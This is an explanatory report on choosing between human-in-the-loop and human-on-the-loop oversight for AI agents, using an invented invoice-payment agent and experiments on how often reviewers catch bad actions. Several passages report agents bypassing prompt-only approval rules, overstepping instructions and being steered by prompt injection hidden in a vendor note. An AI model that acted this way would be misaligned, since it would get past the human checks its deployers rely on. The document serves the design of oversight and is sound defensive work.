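# Documenting why an AI agent's actions are placed under human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight

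## What are human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of an AI agent?

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) and human-on-the-loop (HOTL) are two ways for people to oversee an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. Under HITL oversight, a person must approve an action before it runs. Under HOTL oversight, the action runs without prior approval while a person monitors the agent and can intervene. An organisation that deploys an agent has to choose between them for each kind of action the agent can take. An auditor, a regulator or a new manager will eventually ask why it made those choices, and a written record of the reasons lets it answer without relying on somebody's memory.

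### Agents, tools and actions

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead lists common features in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the framework, agents usually have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are pieces of software that search a database, write a file, send an email or make a payment. The agent acts by calling a tool. Most of the argument about oversight concerns calls that change something in the world, rather than calls that only read information.

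IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to act. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of the agent's capability. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. Because capability doesn't determine the oversight mode, people choose it and can give good or bad reasons for their choice.

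### One payment under each mode

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €4,200 arrives from a packaging firm. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the warehouse recorded a delivery, copies the bank account number from the invoice and prepares a payment instruction. Up to this point, the process is the same in both modes.

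Under HITL, the payment software holds the instruction, and an accounts clerk receives a request that shows the supplier, amount, account number and purchase order. She can approve the payment, correct it or reject it. The payment tool sends the instruction to the bank only after she approves it, so the payment waits if she is away.

Under HOTL, the tool sends the instruction as soon as the agent has prepared it, and the payment appears on the clerk's screen among the morning's others. If she notices that the account number differs from the one the company paid last month, she can pause the agent to stop further payments and ask the bank to recall this one. Recovering the money depends on how quickly she checks the screen and what the bank can still do. If she is at lunch, the €4,200 may reach the packaging firm or a fraudster before she can check the account number.

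When a person does nothing, as when the clerk is at lunch, HITL blocks the action and HOTL lets it through. If the software holds every payment for thirty minutes and then releases it unless the clerk objects, this is HOTL with a delay. She has a chance to act before the money moves, but the payment does not need her approval.

An agent that can pay without the clerk's approval is not really under HITL oversight, so it also matters how the developer enforces the approval step. The developer can write "ask before paying" into the agent's instructions, or build the payment system to reject any payment instruction without an approval attached. IMDA recommends system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

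### Where the terms come from

The ideas are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person monitors it, gives it new orders and takes over when necessary. They also set out a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full computer autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, still begins its history of autonomy levels with that scale. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) was early to document the discomforts of the supervisor's job, describing operators with very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do".

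Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, not as a single scale on which more of one means less of the other, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. On his view, moving an action from HITL to HOTL need not reduce human control, provided the person watching has good means to intervene.

The debate over autonomous weapons brought the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" to a wider public. *Losing Humanity* (2012), written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, distinguishes weapons that use force only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that use force while overseen by an operator who can override them (on the loop), and weapons that need no human input (out of the loop). The report presents this division as already in common use and quotes a US Air Force prediction that people would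 increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop.

Human Rights Watch still counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop, and this qualification applies to any agent. The C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, raised this worry. Peter W. Singer, a robotic-warfare specialist quoted by the organisation, put the time available to override it at half a second. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) later adapted the supervisory control literature into five levels for weapons. He placed "a human must approve before attack" next to a level at which the human has only a restricted time to veto. The thirty-minute payment queue falls at the same boundary between approval and veto.

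Civilian AI policy took up the terms soon afterwards. In April 2019 an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which named three approaches to oversight. A law firm's summary, Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the definition of HITL as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" and notes that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In the guidelines, HOTL covers human involvement in the system's design as well as monitoring of its operation. The guidelines also added human-in-command, the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it. Choosing an oversight mode for supplier payments is a human-in-command decision, since somebody has to make it before any clerk approves or monitors a payment.

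These definitions differ. The European version of HOTL includes design work, which the weapons version leaves out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for any approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. This would probably include the clerk who watches payments go out. Human Rights Watch (2013) found that a US Defense Department directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covered weapons under human supervision, which Human Rights Watch had classified separately. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the level closest to HITL accepts human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", so the confirmation need not come from a person.

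"On the loop" can also be stretched to cover someone who only reads the logs afterwards. That person may discover a wrong payment and help prevent the next one, but cannot stop the first, and the narrow definition of HOTL excludes this arrangement. Because usage varies this much, an outsider learns little from seeing only "HOTL" next to a type of action. A reviewer can check the label only if another sentence states when the person acts and what the person can do.

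### One agent usually mixes the modes

Few agents run under a single mode. The supplier-payment agent also reads invoices, searches the order database and drafts emails. If the company made its clerk approve every database search, the clerk would soon start approving them without reading them. The natural approach is to choose a mode for each action class, which is a group of actions similar enough in effect and risk to get the same mode.

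IMDA describes four levels of human involvement and refers readers to the *Levels of Autonomy* essay for background. Two of its examples concern payments and show how the levels divide one agent's work between HITL and HOTL. The last column of the table below applies the narrow definitions of these terms, but IMDA does not sort its levels this way.

| IMDA's level | When a person must approve | Resulting mode for payments |
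|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | HITL, for payments and for everything else |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | HITL for every payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over its other work |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a predefined amount | HITL above the amount; HOTL below it, if someone is watching |
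| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though audits may follow | HOTL if someone is watching and can intervene; otherwise review after the event |

The two conditions in the last column are easy to overlook. For example, a company that stops requiring approval for payments under €1,000 has HOTL for those payments only if it also gives someone the time and controls to monitor them.

Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their observer has less power than the clerk in the HOTL example. An observer can read activity logs and stop the whole agent with an emergency off-switch, but cannot redirect the agent or change one of its actions. HOTL with the ability to pull a single payment falls between their approver and their observer, so translating between the schemes takes some care.

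IMDA's framework describes a real deployment that mixes forms of oversight, in which Dayos, an enterprise automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

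The first tier is hard to label. Dayos describes it as fully automated, with a reviewer who audits a sample of the agent's actions afterward, every two weeks. But the employee who raised the ticket also confirms the agent's proposal or pushes back on it, so a person is in the loop, though not one with an engineer's knowledge. The phrase "a human approves" doesn't specify which human approves or what that person is able to notice.

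### Three kinds of record

Overseeing an agent can produce three kinds of document that are easily confused. The action log automatically records what the agent did, when, and with which tools. The approval record documents one human decision to approve, change or reject one proposed action. The assignment record states which oversight mode applies to a class of actions, and why. "Assignment record" is a working label, since the industry has no standard term.

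For the invented €4,200 payment, the action log would show that the agent read the invoice at 10:42, matched it to a purchase order, requested approval at 10:43 and sent the payment at 11:20. The approval record would show that the clerk approved it at 11:19 and what information she had in front of her. Neither would include the reason the company requires approval at all, or why the threshold is €1,000 rather than €10,000. Those reasons would be in the assignment record, which might show that the finance director set the threshold in March because the company could seldom recover a larger transfer once it had gone to the wrong account.

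More detail in the first two does not supply the third. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain that runs from source data through inference and decision to the action and its effects. Such a chain records very thoroughly what happened. IMDA suggests that organisations may require a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. This comes closer because it contains reasons, but they explain why the clerk released one payment, not why the company assigned a clerk to review it.

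The published proposal most similar to the assignment record is probably the "autonomy case" from Feng and colleagues. A developer would submit this document to an outside body, with evidence that an agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would issue a certificate if its own tests confirmed this. The document would not have to show that the level is right for a particular task, such as paying suppliers.

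The gap is wider under HOTL, because an action that nobody stops produces no approval record. The company may send thousands of small payments a month that are fully recorded in the action log but that no person decided on individually. The only human decision was to let those payments run without approval, and the reasons for it are not recorded unless someone wrote an assignment record.

The assignment record is nonetheless the one most likely to be missing, more because of how the records are made than because of bad faith. Software writes the action log, and IMDA counts logging among an agent's usual components. The approval record is created when the clerk clicks. An assignment record exists only if somebody writes it, and the agent runs just as well without one. Often there is no obvious moment to write it, either. A vendor ships the product with a default, or an engineer types 1,000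 into a settings file during a trial, and the number stays there after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it, which the file doesn't record. Habit probably contributes too. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people rarely question whether effective oversight is even possible in a given system, and a team that takes the value of a human approver for granted will see little to explain in its choice of mode.

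## What reasons justify choosing one mode over the other?

A sound reason for choosing an oversight mode has to cover both what could go wrong with an action and what a person could do about it. Risk assessments tend to cover what could go wrong more thoroughly. IMDA treats risk as combining likelihood and impact, and lists factors that raise each. An error does more damage when the agent works in a field with little tolerance for mistakes, can reach sensitive data or outside systems, can change data as well as read it, or takes actions that are hard to undo. Errors become more likely when the agent plans its own workflow, when the task is complex, when several agents interact, or when an outside company runs the agent and the customer cannot see how it works.

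IMDA offers these factors for deciding whether an agent suits a job at all. They aren't enough to choose an oversight mode, because requiring human approval may not make a very risky action any safer.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their primary criteria are the effects of a level of automation on the people who work with it: their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria. This order follows from their point that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. For example, a clerk who approves payments all day has a different job from a clerk who makes them, and may be worse at spotting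 a bad payment.

More recent lists combine the two approaches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for software security work: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. For agents in general, the likelihood of error and the number of actions also matter.

### Severity, reversibility and likelihood of error

Severe potential harm is a reason to choose HITL. IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability. A few minutes' delay matters little compared with a serious loss, unless the delay is itself dangerous. An agent that wrongly disconnects a computer during a cyberattack can do harm, but acting too late can do more. A company can also underestimate severity if it assesses each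 action separately. An invoice agent that overpays by €10 on ten thousand invoices loses €100,000, even though no single payment seems to need approval.

Reversibility is probably the reason writers agree on most. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. Practice partly follows this advice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", written specifications that let a coding agent work without step-by-step prompting. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

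It is hard to tell whether an action can be reversed in practice. Somebody has to notice the error first, and IMDA points out that a change becomes difficult to undo once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. Reading can also cause harm. If the agent reads a confidential file and passes it on, nobody can take it back, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent to follow.

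A high likelihood of error also favours HITL, because each review is more likely to find a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". However, a low error rate is difficult to demonstrate. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, stresses that the upper bound on risk stays above zero even after a test with no errors. If an agent's true error rate is p, its chance of making n correct payments in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, a company needs 598 correct payments in a row. Those payments must also be independent, and Lonkar notes that invoices from one supplier may not be. Six hundred correct payments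 to the same packaging firm are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new supplier.

Agents with similar average accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

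### Time, judgement and volume

A short deadline can rule out HITL. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a model by Inagaki (1999) for emergencies such as an engine failure late in an aircraft's takeoff run, when the crew has very little time to respond. In this model, automation should have control whenever the human cannot respond effectively in time.

Time pressure is a weaker argument for HOTL than it seems, because a person who has no time to approve an action usually has no time to stop it either, as with the half-second in which an operator could override the C-RAM gun. Such an arrangement is more accurately described as automation with review afterwards. Many deadlines are also less urgent than they look. A supplier's invoice due in thirty days leaves the clerk plenty of time, and an invoice marked "urgent" may come from a fraudster who wants her to hurry.

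Approval is only useful if the reviewer can tell a right action from a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could diagnose a fault. Similarly, the accounts clerk can see the bank account number in the approval request, but she can't tell whether it is correct unless she compares it with the number on file or phones the supplier.

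Better design can partly fix this. Lonkar proposes giving each reviewer an evidence packet with the extracted value, the matching part of the original document, the system's confidence and the result of any consistency check. IMDA recommends keeping requests short, making the risk clear, and using reviewers with the expertise to evaluate the action. Without this support, HITL approval may be only a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates.

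A reviewer who can't judge a proposed action often can't judge the completed action either, so that inability alone doesn't justify choosing human-on-the-loop oversight. This mode has an advantage when errors become visible through their effects. An engineer may not see what is wrong with a proposed change to a website's settings, but will notice when the site stops loading. If the engineer can restore the old settings in a minute, watching the result may be a better check than reading the proposal.

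A large number of actions favours HOTL. The Singapore Consensus says humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. Reviewers can reach this limit early. If the invented company receives 2,000 invoices a month and a proper check takes five minutes, the checks take about 167 hours a month, roughly one clerk's full-time job.

Review quality may fall well before this point. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a software guard that either allows an agent's action or sends it to a person, who becomes less reliable as more actions arrive for review. The guard's threshold determines how many actions the person reviews, so the best threshold depends on the workload it creates. If this is right, a company can't justify the mode for each class of action entirely separately, because requiring a clerk to approve harmless database searches makes that clerk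 less reliable at reviewing payments.

High volume is a poor reason for HOTL, however, if it also overwhelms the monitor. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it difficult to detect unauthorised actions before they cause harm. A company that cites volume should therefore be able to explain how its monitor copes, for instance with automated alerts for unusual payments.

### Exposure to untrusted input

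An agent that reads material from outsiders, such as supplier invoices, may follow instructions hidden in it (prompt injection). IMDA counts access to external systems as a factor in both likelihood and impact, and recommends human approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the cases in IMDA's framework, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command, but can still require new approval if a similar command looks suspicious.

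Untrusted input is a reason to choose HITL, but an attacker can also deceive the reviewer. If a forged invoice fools the agent, the clerk who sees the same forged account number may approve it. An attacker might also take over the approval channel. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security vendor TokenCore, rejects approval by email or pop-up for this reason and calls for a fingerprint on a trusted device. The fingerprint would prove who approved the payment, but not that the person noticed the forgery.

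A person can also check an agent's input instead of its actions. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. This protects everything the agent does next, but it is probably practical only when there are few messages.

### How Dayos combined its reasons

Dayos sorted its IT requests by three of these considerations: severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The case study appears in IMDA's framework, but the account comes from Dayos. The company also sells Hero, the platform it used to build the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

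| Tier | Examples | Severity and reversibility | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60% of tickets) | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Low severity, fully reversible | The employee who raised the ticket confirms the proposal; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 (30%) | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems | Moderate severity, partially reversible | A qualified engineer must approve the agent's fix before it runs |
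| 3 (10%) | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | High severity, limited reversibility | The agent does not act |

Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no figures for the agent's errors.

The published reasons leave out much of what a reviewer would need. Dayos does not give the scores or explain how it combined them, so it is unclear where a minor but irreversible action would go. The tier descriptions mention only severity and reversibility, so a reviewer cannot tell how the question about human review affected the result. Dayos does not report the agent's error rate or the share of errors that engineers catch. It also omits the total number of tickets, so an outsider cannot tell whether an engineer approves three fixes a day or three hundred. Dayos also does not explain why audits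 take place every two weeks instead of every day.

The claim "fully reversible" most needs support. If an impostor obtains a password reset, Dayos can lock the account again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor has already read. Dayos also puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission modifications in Tier 3, although granting access often means changing a permission. The company's internal documents may contain a good distinction between the two, but the case study does not.

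### A simple cost comparison

Expected-value analysis offers a way to combine several of these reasons. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used it to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method takes the probability of failure, each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A simpler version can compare HITL with HOTL:

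- p is the probability that an action is wrong.
- H is the average loss from a wrong action that nobody stops or reverses.
- d is the share of wrong actions that approval stops.
- q is the share of wrong actions that monitoring stops or reverses.
- c_r and c_m are the costs per action of review and monitoring.

Under HITL, the expected cost per action is p·H·(1−d) + c_r. Under HOTL, it is p·H·(1−q) + c_m. Subtracting one from the other shows that HITL costs less when

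p·H·(d−q) > c_r − c_m.

The left side is the extra loss that approval prevents, and the right side is the extra cost of approval. If approval and monitoring stop the same share of errors, approval prevents no extra loss, so its extra cost isn't justified, however severe the errors are.

Suppose the invented company's British office uses the invoice agent for payments. The agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and each error loses £2,000 on average, so the expected loss without oversight is £10 per payment. A clerk who approves payments stops 60% of the wrong ones and costs £3 per payment. Monitoring costs £0.20 per payment, and its effectiveness depends on whether the company can cancel a payment after the agent has sent it.

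| Type of payment | Share stopped or reversed by monitoring (q) | Cost under HITL | Cost under HOTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant transfer | 0.1 | £10 × 0.4 + £3.00 = £7.00 | £10 × 0.9 + £0.20 = £9.20 |
| Cancellable until evening | 0.5 | £10 × 0.4 + £3.00 = £7.00 | £10 × 0.5 + £0.20 = £5.20 |

Human-in-the-loop oversight is cheaper for instant transfers, while human-on-the-loop oversight is cheaper for cancellable ones. Both rows have the same agent and error rate, so "payments are high-risk" would not adequately justify either choice.

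The formula also gives a break-even point. Approval costs £2.80 more than monitoring and the expected loss is £10, so approval's catch rate has to be at least 28 percentage points higher than monitoring's. To justify HITL, the clerk must catch more than 38% of wrong payments for instant transfers and more than 78% for cancellable payments. The company only has to establish whether her catch rate is above the break-even point, even if it doesn't know the exact figure.

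### What the comparison leaves out

Averages can hide rare large losses. A £2,000 average could mean that 99 errors in a hundred cost £1,000 each and the hundredth costs £101,000. With 2,000 payments a month, the agent would make a £101,000 error about every ten months, and the clerk who catches 60% of errors would still miss one about every two years. If the company couldn't absorb that loss, it should put large payments in a separate action class, whatever the average is. Lonkar makes a related proposal that document-reading systems should have a separate limit on errors in critical fields, such as amounts and account identifiers, and that good performance elsewhere shouldn't compensate for exceeding it.

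The formula also counts every loss as money lost by the company. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection because hiring has a high impact on people. An applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects doesn't benefit from the time the employer saved on review. The employer can't simply offset the applicant's rights against its own costs, and in some fields the law requires a particular mode.

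Companies often haven't measured d and q, and measuring them properly is difficult. A company can plant wrong payments and count how many the clerk stops, but the clerk may find the agent's own errors harder to spot. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. He also argues that people lose some independence when they read the machine's verdict before forming their own view. Suppose the clerk misses 40% of planted errors but 60% of the agent's real ones, a ratio of 1.5. The true value of d is then 0.4 instead of 0.6. HITL for instant transfers would cost £9.00 instead of £7.00 per payment, and its advantage over HOTL would fall from £2.20 to £0.20.

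Reviewers also reject correct actions. Lonkar counts unnecessary changes to correct output as a separate outcome of review, but the formula has no term for them. If the clerk wrongly holds up 1% of good payments, and each one costs £40 in late fees and extra work, HITL costs about £0.40 more per payment, which would reverse the result in the previous paragraph.

### Should prior approval be the default?

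Much of the public case for approval comes from security vendors. Surace would let agents carry out routine work but allow only an authenticated human to approve an irreversible or high-consequence action. A product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that companies must be able to prove that a specific person approved such an action. Otherwise, a criminal who takes over an agent can act at machine speed while appearing to have the company's authority.

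The opposing argument is about volume. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), published with its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, notes that enterprises will soon deploy thousands of agents and that HITL isn't always advisable. The consultancy Thoughtworks contrasts a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day, and can read them closely, with one who faces 100,000 and "approves whatever arrives". Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* describes oversight as essential but insufficient on its own, and recommends adding technical limits that the agent cannot bypass through persuasion.

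The two positions are closer than their headlines suggest. The Yubico manager wants agents to act on their own in most cases, and Thoughtworks doesn't propose abolishing human oversight. The two camps mainly disagree about how to treat actions that nobody has assessed yet. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when it is new and no approval policy covers it, or when the human supervisor is unreachable.

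For actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace, it seems better to start with approval. This limits the damage while the company knows little about the agent, and the clerk's corrections give a first estimate of p. That estimate will be too low if she misses errors, so somebody should also check a sample of the payments she approved. The company also needs an end date or a target for relaxing this default. If it never does, approvals will pile up until the clerk stops reading them, as the critics warn.

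### Withholding the action from the agent

A company doesn't have to choose between HITL and HOTL if it can keep the agent from taking the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks prohibited actions, then automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Because the "allow" rules run before human review, a badly written one lets an action through before anyone sees it.

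Withholding an action from the agent makes most sense when an error would be severe and irreversible and a reviewer would be unlikely to catch it. Approval then provides little protection, and monitoring comes too late. But people must then do the work themselves, which takes time, and they make errors too. A fair comparison would therefore include the cost and error rate of manual work, which Dayos does not report for its Tier 3.

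A company can often restrict part of an agent's action. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer and specifies which employee records the agent may use. Hardware-based controls block anything outside those limits, so the director doesn't have to examine every step.

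The invented invoice agent could have a similar restriction. If the payment system accepts only bank accounts already on file, and only a person can add a new one, the system will block a payment to a forged account number on an invoice. The clerk no longer has to spot the wrong digits among hundreds of routine approvals. She checks new account details when a supplier asks to change them, which happens far less often, so she has time to phone the supplier.

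## How well do people perform in each role?

Both oversight modes depend on a person noticing a wrong action, either in an approval request or among actions that have already run. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the overseer stops. In three recent experiments, people who reviewed agents' approval requests had catch rates between 14% and 76%. There is much less evidence on people who monitor agents.

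### Three experiments on approval

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, so the request looks harmless on its own.

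The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different display. Those who saw only a short description of the action caught 45% of unsafe requests. The catch rate was 57% when the display added the exact details of the action, and 68% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as the log group, but with a statement of what the action and the earlier steps would do together, and caught 76%. Its advantage over the log group is uncertain because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had an interval that included zero. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% with the short description to 86% with the combined statement. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

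*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 paid participants from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. Thirty of them approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post about the user's travels. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call. Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

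Yan also tested two ways of showing people fewer requests. In one group, a model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. These participants saw an average of 10.9 requests, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who reviewed all 18. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the assignment was not fully random. The session was also too short to show whether fewer requests would help a reviewer who works all day.

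The largest test produced the lowest catch rate. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would make "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode an automated check screens the agent's actions, and the user no longer approves each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in a prepared coding environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

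Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and acknowledged that the check might leave users who carefully review every action worse off.

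| Experiment | People who approved actions | Wrong actions shown to each person | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers in four groups | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | 1 per session | 14% |

The catch rate was lowest where wrong actions were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that rarity was the cause, but a company should hesitate to expect the same catch rate as in a test where half the requests are bad. Only about one in 200 of the payments that the clerk reviews for the invented invoice agent is wrong.

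### Why reviewers approve wrong actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first decision of the day, while approval fatigue builds up as people answer many requests and stop reading them closely.

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had answered few requests still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have trusted the agent, failed to recognise the danger or not cared about the outcome.

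Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave similar explanations. They described how they gave up on reviewing information when they were short of time, tired or had too much to read, and clicked through requests that looked familiar. Repeated approval may therefore reflect a need to keep working more than growing trust in the agent.

Even an attentive reviewer sometimes has too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little detail. A request to run "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom report when nothing goes wrong.

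The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that better information helps but takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 seconds with the log and 33 seconds with the combined statement. At 2,000 payments a month, using the combined statement instead of the short description would add about nine hours a month to the clerk's work.

The combined statement follows the principle that an aid should make a conclusion easier to verify instead of merely asserting it, which the researchers draw from work on people's reliance on automation, including Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Reviewers could open the recorded events behind it, but the statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. For those, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the statement or the log. A clearer display can also create false confidence.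 In a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, a design that helped people find errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users approve requests reflexively, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

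The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. If 30 of 1,000 commands should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones. If only five should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%, so a 97% approval rate would mean too many refusals.

Anthropic also compares permission requests with the plans an agent presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, whereas she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. The planted dangerous commands are much better evidence of poor review than either approval rate.

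An approval rate also leaves out actions that people are no longer asked to approve. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off, and that 62% of users have either turned requests off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. A company whose settings allow this may believe it has human-in-the-loop oversight when its employees have removed the approval step.

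Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic does not describe assigning users to the modes at random, and people who approve manually may do different work.

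### How well people monitor

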